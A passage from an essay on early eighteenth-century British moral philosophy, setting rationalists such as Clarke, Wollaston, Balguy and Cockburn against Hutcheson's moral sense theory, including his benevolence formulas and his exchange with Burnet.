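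Hutcheson's objection about trifles is stronger. Throwing away something useful but cheap denies its usefulness as plainly as a great crime denies some other fact, but it is not a great crime. Wollaston answered that guilt increases with the importance of the truth denied. But, as Hutcheson noticed, falsehood doesn't increase with importance. It is exactly as false to tell a man that his penny isn't his as to tell him that his estate isn't his. So the importance has to come from something other than truth, and Wollaston doesn't explain what that is.

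Hume added ruder examples in the *Treatise*. A passer-by who sees a man through a window with his neighbour's wife may wrongly suppose that she is the man's own wife. If adultery is wrong because it causes false beliefs, the man can avoid doing wrong by closing the shutters. On the same view, a burglar who climbs in quietly by a ladder is innocent, since either nobody sees him or they see exactly what he is. People with a squint must be wicked, since they often mislead others about whom they are addressing.

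These examples are funny but not quite fair. Wollaston said that the wrongdoer denies a truth, and one can do that without deceiving anybody, for example by writing a lie in a diary that no one will read. Hume's other objections are better. He argued that Wollaston reasons in a circle. Someone who steals a coat denies that it belongs to its owner, but to say that it belongs to someone is already to say that other people ought to leave it alone. Without that moral claim, it is hard to find any fact about the coat that the thief has denied. Hume also asked why it should be wrong to assert a falsehood by one's actions. Wollaston could reply that it defies God, who made things as they are, but then he needs an earlier duty not to defy God. Cudworth had found the same kind of gap in command theories.

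### What are actions fit for?

These objections don't apply to Clarke's own theory, because he never claimed that actions are statements, but he still had to explain what fitness is. Boeker describes how Hutcheson pressed the defenders of fitness to explain what relation they meant. We ordinarily call something fit *for* a purpose. A knife is as fit for stabbing someone as it is for cutting bread, so if fitness only means serving some end, we still need to know which ends are good.

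John Balguy, a clergyman who defended Clarke's position in *The Foundation of Moral Goodness*, replied in effect that moral fitness is a relation between an agent and an action on one side and the object of the action on the other, not fitness for a purpose. Ribeiro's *Racionalismo e sentimentalismo na filosofia moral britânica moderna* quotes a passage in which Balguy says that reverence from human beings is as plainly fit for a perfect being as twice three is equal to six, and that asking for a reason would be as absurd as asking why a whole is greater than a part. His reply answers the question about the knife, but it leaves him with nothing to say to someone who thinks carefully about the agent, the action and the object and still doesn't see the fitness.

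Catharine Cockburn, who defended Clarke in the 1740s, said more about where fitness comes from. Voluntarists objected that relations between creatures must depend on God's will, because creatures do. According to Boeker, Cockburn answered that God chooses which beings to create, but can't create beings with a certain nature and then give them other relations, since they would then be different beings. Clarke had already said that God makes and destroys things as he pleases but can't alter their proportions while they exist. Cockburn put more weight on the particular nature of human beings. She wrote that they constantly need one another's help, are capable of social affections and have a conscience, so virtue is the law of their nature.

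On Cockburn's version, an action is fit for creatures of a certain kind, which makes fitness much less mysterious but also makes morality less like mathematics. Two and three would make five whatever creatures God had made, but creatures who never needed help might owe one another very little. People are also vain and quarrelsome by nature as well as sociable, so Cockburn needed a way to decide which parts of our nature set the standard. She relied on conscience, which she insisted depends on the judgement of the understanding and is not a "blind instinct".

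Cockburn also cleared up a confusion in Clarke. He sometimes wrote as though obligation were a man's judgement against himself, and at other times as though it were the "eternal reason of things". On the first view, a man who had stopped condemning himself would no longer be obliged. Cockburn held that the uneasiness we feel after doing wrong is a consequence of the obligation and not its foundation, since a man who condemns himself must already believe that he had an obligation and broke it.

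### How seeing a truth could move anyone

Suppose that Anne does see that cheating is unfit. Why should this stop her? Hutcheson made fun of moralists who thought that knowing the relations of things could move a person who had no desire or affection. Eggers (2019), in *Moral motivation in early-18th century moral rationalism*, argues that this was a caricature. He distinguishes a strong rationalism, on which beliefs alone motivate people, from a weak one, on which people need a belief and a desire but the belief is the main source, typically because it produces the desire. In his view the leading rationalists, including Clarke and Balguy, all held the weak version. (He leaves out Wollaston, who wrote too little about motives for anyone to tell.)

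The evidence about Clarke comes largely from his other sermons. There he says that appetites and passions excite people to act while reason directs them, and that "bare abstract Understanding" would leave people too sluggish. He also says that truth and right are naturally attractive. His belief in free will complicates matters. According to Clarke, the mind's last judgement before an action is only a "moral motive", and the physical cause of the action is the agent's own power to move himself. The Clarke scholar Ezio Vailati infers that judgements and passions cause nothing. Eggers suggests instead that passions come after the choice and link the power of self-motion to what the person does. But passions that "excite" people to act seem to come before a choice. Eggers himself says that Clarke never treated the question systematically, and I doubt that the texts settle it.

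Balguy wrote after Hutcheson had raised the problem, and he is much clearer. Asked what moves a man to choose a virtuous action, he answers that the man's approval of it is reason enough, unless a stronger reason overrules it. He adds that virtue produces "a real Affection for itself" in everyone who considers it attentively, and that it is not strange for people to choose what they love. So the man sees that the action is right, approves of it, and then comes to love it and do it. Balguy compares him to an inquirer who wants the truth whether or not it will profit him.

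One passage fits Eggers's reading less well. Balguy says that people need instincts to prompt them to their duty because they are weak and thoughtless, but that virtue would have been possible, though rarer, without any. Eggers suggests that Balguy meant only self-interested instincts, or that he was thinking of God. Either suggestion may be right, but Balguy may simply have wanted to keep open the possibility of a purely rational virtue.

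Hutcheson claimed that no reason can excite us to act before we have some affection. Eggers thinks the rationalists could happily accept this, which seems to me too generous. Balguy can agree that nobody acts without an affection, but he thinks the perception of virtue comes first and produces the affection. For Hutcheson, reason shows us how to satisfy affections we already have. They still disagree about whether understanding something can by itself make a person want what he didn't want before. Balguy says it can, but his evidence is that attentive people come to love virtue, and Hutcheson could say they were disposed to love it all along. Hume later built one of his main arguments against the rationalists on this question.

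### Mathematics or beauty

Gill contrasts the rationalists' analogy between morality and mathematics with the sentimentalists' analogy between morality and beauty. Balguy's talk of admiring and loving virtue sounds closer to the second. Ribeiro finds that a good deal of moral experience fits both. In morals, as in geometry and the arts, judges improve with practice, start from some basic intuitions and revise their particular verdicts. He thinks the comparison with mathematics better explains why moral demands seem necessary and independent of the senses, while the comparison with beauty better explains why moral thinking is often so unsystematic and why we can understand someone who disagrees with us about morals. He concludes that neither comparison settles the dispute, but that the mathematical one faces greater difficulties.

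I think he is right about that, partly because of a test Clarke himself proposed. Travellers had reported nations with no idea of moral obligation. Clarke doubted the reports, but said that even if they were true they would prove nothing, since many nations also don't know that a square is double a triangle with the same base and height. Ignorance isn't disagreement, though, and he admitted that a nation of rational and thoughtful people whose moral ideas were directly contrary to his own would be "a weighty objection". Hobbes comes close to being such a case. He was rational and thoughtful, and he denied that anything was unjust before there was a law. If a geometer rejects a simple proof, we can usually show him the step he has misunderstood. Clarke could only say that people who deny such plain moral truths must be extremely stupid, corrupt or perverse, which looks like a way of making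 sure that no disagreement ever counts against his view.

The comparison with beauty accounts for this case better. Shaftesbury wrote that an "inward eye" distinguishes the fair from the foul in people's actions as soon as we see them. Hume agreed that beauty depends on the proportion and position of parts, but denied that perceiving beauty is only perceiving those relations. A surveyor could measure every column of a temple correctly and feel nothing. Perhaps Hobbes could likewise know every relation between a murderer and his victim and lack only the response to them.

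A building might well look ugly to creatures with different eyes, but nobody wants to say that murder would be all right among creatures who enjoyed watching it. Here the rationalists have much the stronger intuition. They also borrowed from their opponents. Clarke calls virtue "lovely" and says that no geometrical figures fit together as visibly as God's attributes and the duties of his creatures. He evidently thought that this beauty could be perceived and would exist even if nobody enjoyed it.

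### Repaying the loan

Clarke borrows an example from Cicero to show that an act's wrongness doesn't depend on punishment. A good man could get all his neighbour's wealth by the slightest movement of his finger, and he is certain that neither God nor man would ever suspect it. Clarke says the man would still think he ought not to do it, though he adds that nothing can really be hidden from God. The case is even harder than Hume's secret loan, because it removes the divine witness as well as the human ones. Clarke lists keeping faith among the things that are good in their own nature, so he would tell the borrower to repay the loan, whatever the borrower believes about the next world.

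It is less clear that the rule of equity requires the borrower to repay the loan. Most borrowers, if they had lent the money, would think it reasonable to want it back. But Hume's lender may be a debauchee whom the money would only harm. The borrower can say, sincerely and consistently, that if he were ruining himself like that, it would be reasonable for people to keep money from him. And if his own family is hungry, the rule of benevolence seems to favour keeping the money. Clarke needs a further premise to reach the right answer, that a promise binds even when keeping it does no good, and he would say that we simply see this. Sidgwick, who admired Clarke's search for self-evident principles more than most people have, reported that "I ought to keep my promises" was not self-evident to him.

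Wollaston would say that a borrower who keeps the money denies that he promised to return it, even if he keeps it in secret. But the borrower might admit to himself that he promised and that the money isn't his, and still keep it. Cockburn can explain why creatures who depend on one another need to rely on promises in general. Like Berkeley and Paley, she would then have to explain why that general need matters when breaking this promise will not make anyone less trusting, except perhaps one miser.

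Balguy's borrower repays because he sees that repaying is right and has come to love doing what is right. Hume called this kind of motive circular. He assumed that an action gets its merit from the motive behind it, so there must be some other good motive for repaying before anyone can repay because it is right. Balguy would reject that assumption. In his view, the borrower's relation to the lender makes repaying right, and the borrower can see this before he has any motive to repay.

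## A moral sense that responds to motives: Shaftesbury and Hutcheson

Shaftesbury and Hutcheson held the view Balguy rejected, that when we praise or blame an action, we are judging its motive. On this view, a man who repays a loan only because he fears the bailiffs has done nothing admirable, even if the lender is glad to have the money. They therefore had to explain why one person's motives please or offend somebody else, who may have nothing to gain or lose by them.

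Shaftesbury's *Inquiry concerning Virtue* begins with affections that people share with other animals, such as fondness for their young. A creature is good, in his sense, if its affections lead it to promote the good of its kind. Human beings can also reflect on their affections. Someone who has felt pity, or has seen another person act from it, can think about the pity and like it. Someone who loses his temper with a servant may later dislike his anger. Shaftesbury calls this liking or dislike a new affection directed at the first one, and he thinks it arises as naturally as our pleasure in shapes and colours. Only a creature capable of this second kind of affection can be virtuous. He remarks that we may call a bad horse vicious, but nobody calls a gentle horse virtuous, because it has never recognised that gentleness is worth having.

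Hutcheson turned this suggestion into a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, the subtitle of his 1725 *Inquiry* promised to explain and defend Shaftesbury's principles against Mandeville, the author of *The Fable of the Bees*. But Hutcheson disagreed with Shaftesbury, or with one reading of him, about motives. Some moralists agreed with Hutcheson that virtue pleases us immediately, but thought we do good to get that pleasure, as we might buy a picture. Hutcheson denied that even this refined pleasure is a virtuous person's motive.

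### From motive to approval

Suppose a stranger jumps into a river and pulls out a child. An onlooker infers that he did it out of concern for the child. She feels pleasure at this without deciding to, approves of him and wishes him well. If she then learns that he had first asked how much the parents would pay, and would have let a poor child drown, she loses most of her pleasure, though the child is as safe as before.

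Hutcheson holds that every moral judgement works like this, and that the motive we approve of is always some form of benevolence. He tests the claim on the traditional virtues. Temperance that made nobody fitter to serve God or other people would only be good for the health. Courage with no regard to defending the innocent, righting wrongs or even protecting oneself would, he says, only qualify a person for Bedlam, the London madhouse. The discoveries of fire and iron were as useful as anything people have done, but if the discoverers made them by accident or for their own profit, we see no benevolence in them. We can also admire a failed attempt to help as much as a successful one.

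Hutcheson considers harmless self-love morally indifferent, along with good results that the agent didn't intend. Unforeseen bad results are harder to judge, since a careless person may do great damage without meaning to. Hutcheson says the guilt lies in the earlier failure to find out what harm the action might do, because someone who cared enough about other people would have tried to find out.

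For Hutcheson, the moral response to a motive involves more than enjoyment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* cites his example, from the later *Illustrations*, that nobody approves of eating a bunch of grapes as virtuous, however pleasant it is. In the 1726 edition of the *Inquiry*, he says the response also includes love towards the person who acted. In later editions he writes of approbation and condemnation, and adds that these are probably simple ideas, which nobody can explain further to a person who has never had them.

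### Why he called it a sense

Hutcheson defines a sense as any disposition of the mind to receive an idea from an object that comes before it, whether or not we want to. Sight and a good ear for music both fit this definition. Two people may hear the same notes equally well while only one hears the harmony. Hutcheson thinks approval resembles these cases because we can't produce it at will and can feel it without first working out that an action is useful to us.

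Hutcheson qualifies the comparison with sight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguishes the external senses, which give us simple ideas like colours, from internal senses, which respond to ideas we already have. The moral sense is internal, so we don't see benevolence the way we see red. The onlooker at the river had to interpret what the stranger was doing, and she could have been wrong.

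Hutcheson accepted Locke's argument that people are born with no ideas or principles in their minds. In his view, a newborn has no idea of kindness, and so can't know that it is good, but is naturally disposed to be pleased by kindness on meeting it later. Hutcheson compares this to our enjoyment of harmonious music, which requires no knowledge of mathematics. He also argues that custom and education couldn't have created this disposition, because they can only change our opinions about which actions are useful or harmful, and can't supply a new kind of idea. Gay soon challenged this argument by trying to derive moral feelings from association.

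Hutcheson uses this division between feeling and opinion to explain moral disagreement. The moral sense makes us approve of benevolence, but we need reason to judge which actions help people. People who prize liberty and think little of the dangers of war see a rebellion as public-spirited, while more timid people, who consider civil war the worst of evils, find it odious. Hutcheson explains the Spartan law on theft, which Clarke had also discussed, in the same way. The Spartans cared little about secure possessions and wanted hardy, cunning young men, so they thought skilful stealing served the public. Hutcheson concludes that absurd customs are better evidence that people lack reason than that they lack a moral sense.

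To his credit, Hutcheson says what evidence would refute him, namely a country where people look on cold-blooded murder and torture with indifference, even when nobody gains by them. But when travellers report that some nation kills its old people and approves of it, he replies that it must do so under some appearance of kindness, perhaps to spare them the infirmities of age. He may often be right, but if he can supply a kind intention whenever people approve of something cruel, no report could count against him.

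It is less clear what Hutcheson thought goodness *is*. He defines it as a quality we apprehend in actions that procures approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two readings. On the first, an action's goodness is just its causing approval in observers. On the second, the action is good independently of our approval, which is how we detect its goodness. The article leans towards the second reading, partly because Hutcheson's posthumous *System of Moral Philosophy* states that virtue pleases us because it is excellent, not the other way round. The difference matters if God could have given us a different moral sense, a possibility that Hutcheson's critics pressed.

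### Is approval self-interest in disguise?

Hutcheson's main opponents in the *Inquiry* are egoists, who say that we approve of virtue because it benefits us. Hutcheson replies that if this were true, we would feel about a generous friend much as we feel about a fruitful field, since both are useful. We would also take a blow from a neighbour as calmly as an equal injury from a falling beam.

The egoist can reasonably reply that gratitude and anger can affect what people do next but have no effect on fields and beams, so a selfish creature would do well to reserve them for people. Hutcheson then imagines two men who do us the same service, one because he delights in our happiness and the other for his own ends, and says we feel quite differently about them. The egoist can explain this too, since the first man is more likely to help us again. Hutcheson's better example is a friend who has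 ruined himself by helping us. The friend can do nothing more for us, yet we go on loving him, whereas we would stop caring about an exhausted field. The egoist has to say that gratitude began as a useful response and continues here out of habit.

The useful traitor raises a similar problem. Someone who sells his country to us may benefit us as much as a hero who defends ours, but Hutcheson says we can "love the Treason, and hate the Traitor". An egoist will reply that hating the traitor is only prudent, because a man who has betrayed one side may betray another. That reply doesn't apply to Hutcheson's companion example. He compares refugee craftsmen, whose skills had enriched his own country, with the leaders of the Dutch revolt against Spain, who founded a republic that became his country's rival in trade. The craftsmen had been far more useful, but Hutcheson is confident that his readers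 admire the Dutch leaders more.

The egoist might say that we want public-spirited magistrates of our own and therefore gain by honouring public spirit everywhere. Hutcheson replies that such arguments show only that we could, after long reflection, find a selfish reason to approve of what we already admire at first sight. People who cannot follow the reasoning admire public spirit just as much.

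The hero in a distant age, whom Clarke had also mentioned, can do us no good. Some egoists said we imagine ourselves living in his time and enjoying his protection. Hutcheson asks why we don't then imagine ourselves on the winning side. Sinon, who tricked the Trojans into taking the wooden horse into their city, was very useful to the Greeks, and a reader of Virgil could picture himself as a Greek. In later editions Hutcheson adds that we could as easily imagine being a miser's heir as a hero's friend, and that we admire brave attempts that failed and so helped nobody.

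Other egoists said that whatever benefits mankind eventually benefits each of us a little. Hutcheson answers with the example of a traveller who digs up treasure that an ancient Greek miser buried. The miser has done more for this traveller than Codrus, the king who died to save Athens, so by the egoists' reasoning the traveller ought to regard the miser as a great hero.

An egoist could still reply that since none of us knows which side we might have been on, it is safest to favour qualities that help most people in most situations. That would explain our dislike of Sinon. But a person who followed this policy would approve of just what Hutcheson says we approve of, and the egoist would have to show that our approval comes from a hidden calculation, even though it feels nothing like one.

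Finally, Hutcheson argues that nobody can bribe us into approving of an action. A greedy man dislikes an unprofitable trade, but if someone offers him a large enough premium, he will take it up with complete satisfaction. If someone offers us money to cheat an orphan, we may do it, but we still won't approve of it. Similarly, a doctor can persuade us to swallow a foul medicine but can't make it taste pleasant.

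This argument seems weaker than Hutcheson thought. Nobody can pay a man to stop fearing a cliff, but his fear is hardly disinterested. In pages he added to later editions, Hutcheson himself says that we can't produce any affection at will, including fear. So the failure of bribes shows that approval, unlike the greedy man's opinion of the trade, isn't an estimate of what an action will bring us today. A selfish concern could still have formed the feeling in the first place.

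### Whether anyone acts from benevolence

Even if our approval is disinterested, the benevolence we approve of might not exist. Hutcheson therefore also has to show that people sometimes want others to be happy for those others' sake. Egoists said that parents look after their children because the children's happiness gives them pleasure. Hutcheson compares such parents with merchants in a partnership, each of whom gains when one of them prospers. A contract joins the merchants' interests, but a parent's interest is joined to the child's by love. A parent doesn't feel the child's hunger, but is distressed by it because the parent already loves the child, so the love can't be a result of the shared interest.

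Hutcheson makes a similar point about pity. If we only wanted to be rid of our own discomfort, we could look away from people in distress, but we crowd around them. In the later editions he adds a harder case, in which God tells a good man that he is about to be annihilated, but that at that moment he may choose whether his children, his friend and his country will be happy or miserable afterwards. The man will know nothing of the result. Hutcheson asks whether he would care any less than before.

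The egoist can reply only that the man wants the pleasure of dying with a comforting thought. Hutcheson doubts that anyone wants a pleasure so strongly when he knows it will be over in minutes. And the thought would comfort the man only if he already cared what happened to his family. This argument is much better than the one about bribes, though it proves only that some people have disinterested desires.

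Hutcheson wanted to show that benevolence extends, more weakly, to everyone. He asks us to imagine a band of pirates stranded for ever on a desert island, where they can do no further harm. Would we rather they killed one another, or became kind and founded a decent society with laws and families? He thinks everybody would wish for the second. Most people probably would, but the wish requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice for a stranger.

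### Measuring benevolence

Because virtue lies in the motive, and we can't look into other people's hearts, we have to estimate their benevolence from what they do. Hutcheson offered formulas for this. He writes *M* for the "moment", or quantity, of public good that a person produces, *B* for the person's benevolence and *A* for his abilities. The good he does depends on both how much he cares and how much he is able to do:

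M = B × A, and therefore B = M/A.

If two people do equal good (*M*), the one with less ability (*A*) has shown more benevolence (*B*). Self-love complicates the estimate because it can push a person towards a good action or hold him back from it. Hutcheson writes *S* for self-love and *I* for the private interest at stake, and sets *I* = *S* × *A*. When private interest favours the action, *M* = (*B* + *S*) × *A*, so *B* = (*M* − *I*)/*A*. When it opposes the action, benevolence has to overcome self-love, so *M* = (*B* − *S*) × *A* and *B* = (*M* + *I*)/*A*.

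Suppose that three people with an ability of 3 each do 12 units of public good:

| Private interest | Calculation | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12/3 | 4 |
| A gain of 6 | (12 − 6)/3 | 2 |
| A loss of 6 | (12 + 6)/3 | 6 |

Hutcheson says that we should subtract a person's gain only if that person intended it and would otherwise have done less good or none. A surgeon who takes a fee but would have operated for nothing keeps his score of 4. An unforeseen loss adds nothing to the score. An observer therefore can't apply the formula to the outward facts alone, and has to guess at the motives he hoped to measure.

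Hutcheson's algebra also uses S × A both for the private good that a self-interested person gets for himself and for the share of the public good that his self-interest produces. These need not be equal, since a small reward might induce a lazy man to do an enormous amount of good. The numbers in the table work only as comparisons, because Hutcheson says elsewhere that perfect virtue is doing all the good one can, so that M = A and B = 1, which makes a score of 4 impossible on that scale.

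Hutcheson's division of the good a person does by their ability to do it is still a real insight, and he draws a further argument against egoism from it. We don't like a barren farm any better for hearing that it yields as much as it can, but we think much more highly of a small kindness when we learn that it was all a poor man could do. If we valued people only for what we got from them, their abilities would make no difference to us. For Hutcheson, the most joyful consequence of his calculation was that an honest tradesman who does all the good his station allows can equal a general or a prince in virtue.

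Hutcheson left the formulas out of the fourth edition of his *Inquiry*, which appeared in 1738. He explained in the preface that some mathematical expressions had on second thoughts "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general idea stayed the same.

### The greatest happiness for the greatest numbers

Hutcheson is now best known for a sentence that appears shortly before the formulas: "that Action is best, which procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". Wolfgang Leidhold, in his introduction to *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, credits Hutcheson with coining the phrase. Jeremy Bentham and his followers later made it a slogan for utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness.

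In context, the sentence explains how to choose when several benevolent actions are open to us. Hutcheson says that our moral sense, which approves of benevolence, leads us to compare them by the happiness we expect from each. The better action is the one that reaches more people, if each person would be made equally happy, or the one that makes people happier, if the numbers are equal. He adds in brackets that the "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" may make up for smaller numbers, an exception that Bentham would not have liked.

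Hutcheson therefore uses the sentence to rank actions and the formulas to rank the people who perform them. A rich man may do the best action available from mediocre motives, while a poor man who does far less good may deserve more admiration. Hutcheson's order of explanation also differs from Bentham's. A Benthamite tests our moral feelings by the happiness they promote, whereas Hutcheson, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, derives the rule about happiness from what the moral sense approves.

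### Repaying the miser

The secrecy of Hume's loan poses little problem for Hutcheson. The borrower knows his own motives even if nobody else does, and gaining the money can't make him approve of treachery. He doesn't need to expect a Last Judgment to disapprove of it, since Hutcheson observes that many people who hardly think about future rewards have high notions of honour and abhor injustice. If the lender lent the money out of kindness, keeping it would also be ungrateful.

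A harder case is the rich miser who lent money for profit to a man whose children are now hungry. Hutcheson says a benefit does more good the needier its recipient, and he calls gifts from the poor to the wealthy foolish unless they are small tokens of gratitude. If the borrower keeps the money out of love for his children, he acts from a kind affection and seems to produce more happiness than he would by repaying.

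Hutcheson saw the difficulty, and near the end of the *Inquiry* he gives the example of a wealthy miser who calls in a loan from a hard-working poor tradesman. The miser does harm by demanding the money, but denying lenders the right to demand repayment would do more harm. He similarly defends laws that forbid a whole class of actions, including some useful ones, because people would make too many mistakes if they were free to pick the exceptions.

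Like Paley's appeal to general rules, this is a better reason for wanting debtors to pay than for paying this particular debt. Berkeley would have allowed no exception, but Hutcheson allows a person to break a generally useful law in a very important instance if he is resolved to suffer the penalty. A borrower who relies on secrecy can't claim this permission, because he doesn't intend to suffer the penalty. A borrower who kept the money to feed his children, admitted it and went to prison apparently could claim it.

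## What could correct or overrule a moral feeling: Hutcheson's critics and Butler

People who admire the borrower for feeding his children, confessing and going to prison may still wonder whether they ought to. Hutcheson had explained where such feelings come from. In April 1725, soon after the *Inquiry* appeared, the clergyman Gilbert Burnet asked how anyone could tell whether such feelings were right.

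### Burnet's further test

Burnet was a chaplain to George I and a follower of Clarke. A favourable review of the *Inquiry* in the *London Journal* provoked him to write to the paper, and Hutcheson replied there. Tilley (2012) reports in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* that the exchange ran until Christmas Day. Burnet wrote five letters as Philaretus (lover of virtue) and Hutcheson three as Philanthropus (lover of mankind). Burnet died the next year, and a London printer reissued the correspondence in 1735 as *Letters between the late Mr. Gilbert Burnet, and Mr. Hutchinson*.

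Burnet asked whether virtue should please us, without denying that it does. Boeker quotes his complaint that he needed "some further test, some more certain rule" to tell him whether his moral sense was right. Until he had one, he couldn't enjoy the pleasures of his moral sense without a secret uneasiness, because he distrusted every pleasure he hadn't yet found to be reasonable. The question is fair, since crowds have warmly approved of persecution, and their approval was no evidence that it was right.

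Burnet also argued from certainty. If we keep asking what a moral claim rests on, we may reach a truth of reason, which Burnet thought was self-evident and could be used to prove other claims, as in geometry. If we stop instead at a natural affection or a moral sense, we have stopped at something nobody has proved. But nobody has proved a self-evident truth either, so Burnet has to explain why seeing that something is true may end the inquiry when feeling that it is good may not. His best answer would be that God could have given us different feelings but couldn't have made different things self-evident. Balguy soon pressed that point.

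Burnet and Hutcheson meant different things by "moral sense". Tilley points out that Burnet used the phrase for a pleasure we feel after judging by reason that an action is right, whereas Hutcheson used it for the source of the judgement. Burnet therefore conceded much less than he seemed to when he said that the moral sense generally agrees with reason.

### Exciting and justifying reasons

Hutcheson's fuller answer is the *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728), the second treatise in *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*. Burnet wanted actions to conform to reason, so Hutcheson asks what people mean by the reason for an action, and distinguishes two kinds. An *exciting reason* is a truth about an action that moves someone to do it. A lover of luxury, for example, pursues wealth because wealth buys pleasures. A *justifying reason* is a truth about an action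 that makes us approve of it. We approve of risking one's life in a just war because this helps to preserve our honest countrymen, or shows public spirit. Hutcheson claims that every exciting reason presupposes a desire and every justifying reason presupposes a moral sense.

If we ask the lover of luxury why he wants pleasure, he has no further reason to give. He could say that he has an instinct to pursue his own happiness, but then the instinct moves him, not the proposition that he has one. Hutcheson's comparison is with rhubarb, which strengthens the stomach, while the proposition that it does so has no such effect. Similarly, a benevolent soldier risks his life for his country because it is a valuable part of mankind and he wants mankind to be happy, but he has no further reason for wanting this. If every end needed a further reason, we would want each thing for the sake of another forever.

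Some of Hutcheson's opponents argued that anyone who wants happiness must want the happiness of a million people more than the happiness of one, because it is a greater quantity. Hutcheson asks whose happiness this person wants. If he wants only his own, the argument relies on self-love, and if he wants the million to be happy, he already cares about them. If he has neither desire, the truth that a hundred "felicities" are more than one won't move him to act, just as the truth that a hundred stones are more than one won't move a man to pile up stones unless he wants a heap.

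The example of the man with the stones is more persuasive than the argument from an endless series of reasons. That argument shows that reasons must stop somewhere, and Burnet could say that they stop at the self-evident truth that other people's happiness is worth pursuing. But the man with the stones fully understands the sum and does nothing about it, and it is easy to imagine someone who responds to other people's happiness in the same way. Balguy held that attention to virtue produces love of it, so he would have to say that such a person isn't paying attention.

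Hutcheson then asks the same questions about approval. If someone says we approve of pursuing the public good because God pursues it, Hutcheson asks why we approve of joining in God's ends. If the answer is that God is our benefactor, he asks why we approve of joining in a benefactor's ends. Someone may say instead that it is best for everyone to be happy. If "best" means morally best, the argument is circular. If it means happiest, Hutcheson asks why we approve of the happiness of the whole, and thinks the only answer is that we have a sense that makes us do so. Appealing to obligation doesn't help either. He finds only two clear meanings in the statement that a man is obliged to do something. Either the man must do it to be happy, or every spectator who considered the case fully would approve of his doing it and disapprove of his omitting it. The first meaning, which is close to Paley's,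 presupposes self-love, and the second presupposes the moral sense.

Hutcheson's distinction between exciting and justifying reasons differs from the one philosophers now draw between the considerations that moved a person to act and those that really count in favour of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hutcheson treats the two distinctions as the same. The encyclopedia's page on anti-rationalist arguments denies this, because Hutcheson's justifying reason is whatever in fact makes us approve. The second page seems right. Exciting reasons also differ from their modern counterpart on Tilley's reading, which takes an exciting reason to be a fact that would move someone who was reasoning without mistakes. A man who ignores one has therefore made some mistake, so exciting reasons have more to do with what he should do, given his desires, than the word "exciting" suggests.

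Burnet had asked what makes approval correct, but a justifying reason explains only what prompts it. Tilley also argues that the discussion of exciting reasons does nothing to show that moral ideas come from a sense, because even if nobody acts without a desire, we might still use reason to discover which actions are right. He concludes that Hutcheson included the discussion mainly to answer Burnet.

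### What reasoning can correct

The defenders of reason replied that we judge even our senses and affections, so we must have a standard that comes before them. Hutcheson agreed that reasoning corrects the senses all the time, as when a distant tower looks small or a sick man finds wholesome food bitter. But he argued that nobody infers from this that size and bitterness are kinds of conformity to reason, or that someone who had never seen or tasted anything could have an idea of them.

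He thinks moral correction works the same way. A tender-hearted onlooker may rashly think it cruel to punish a child or hang a criminal. By reasoning she learns that the punishment does more good than harm, and then the same moral sense that made her condemn it may lead her to approve of it.

Hutcheson also wanted people to discipline their feelings. In the first treatise of the *Essay* he recommends a habit of stopping before we act to examine what our passions are aimed at. This includes the kind passions, since tenderness towards one person can hurry us into doing a much greater harm. He complains that men who seduced women disguised their cruelty as politeness and high spirits, and he asks them to consider how they would resent the same treatment of a wife, a child or a sister. Hume and Smith later gave this sort of imaginative correction a much larger role.

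None of this corrects the moral sense itself. When a tower looks small, we can walk up to it and measure it, and the sick man can remember how the food tasted last week. But if two people agree about every effect of a hanging and about everybody's motives, and one approves while the other is disgusted, Hutcheson has no similar check to offer them. He could appeal to what most people feel, since he thought that all people share the same moral sense, but that would only show which response is usual.

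The comparison with size also helps Burnet more than Hutcheson admits. We correct our impression of the tower's size by finding out how big it really is. If we can correct moral feelings in that way, actions must have some goodness that the feelings can be wrong about.

### A sense that approved of cruelty

Hutcheson himself imagines two men with opposite moral senses, one approving of kindness and the other of malice. Each would think the other's sense perverted. Hutcheson says that neither sense is morally good or evil, just as the power of tasting is neither sweet nor bitter. Still, the first man is better off, because he enjoys doing things that other people will repay with kindness, while the second enjoys doing things that make people want to destroy him. A rational creature with no moral sense could see this difference. But Hutcheson admits that an observer who cared about neither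 man, and had nothing to hope or fear from them, would be indifferent to which sense they had.

Balguy thought this was fatal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his charge that Hutcheson's scheme makes virtue "of an arbitrary and positive nature", which is to say that it holds only because someone laid it down, like the date on which a tax falls due. Virtue would depend on instincts that God could have made the opposite of what they are, and might still reverse. If he had given us a sense that approved of cruelty, then cruelty would have been a virtue. (Price renewed the objection thirty years later.)

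In the *Illustrations*, Hutcheson replies to an objection of this kind. He accepts that a malicious moral sense would have given us just as much immediate pleasure in approving of ourselves. But the actions we now approve of also bring us all our other pleasures, while the actions a malicious sense approved of would have brought us every other sort of torment. A God with anything like our kind affections therefore had an exciting reason to give us the sense we have. We can approve of him for doing so, because his choice shows benevolence.

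Hutcheson's argument isn't circular if the question is whether God was ever likely to give us a malicious sense. The claim that God wants his creatures to be happy is about what God wants, and Hutcheson can support it from the way creatures are made, without first assuming that kindness is good. God could have given us a malicious sense, but he wouldn't have, because he wants us to be happy.

The reply is circular if it is meant to answer Burnet's question of whether we are *right* to approve of kindness. We praise God for giving us this moral sense only because we have it. We would praise a malicious God in the same way if he had given us a malicious sense. Hutcheson had complained that a voluntarist who praises God's laws says only that God wills what he wills. Balguy could raise a similar objection, that Hutcheson says only that God has a quality God made us approve of when he praises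 God's benevolence.

Hutcheson's opponents said that even beings with no moral sense would have seen that a benevolent constitution was more reasonable than a malicious one. Hutcheson replied that such beings could have reasoned equally well about both, and discovered that one would make people happy and the other miserable. If his opponents call only the first "reasonable", they are using the word for whatever they approve of. This is a good challenge to Balguy to say what more the word means, but it doesn't remove his objection. If goodness is whatever wins our approval, cruelty would have been good in creatures who approved of it. If goodness is independent of our approval, as Hutcheson's later *System* suggests, then a malicious sense would be mistaken, and Hutcheson still has to tell Burnet how we could know whether ours is mistaken too.

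### How far Clarke and Hutcheson differed

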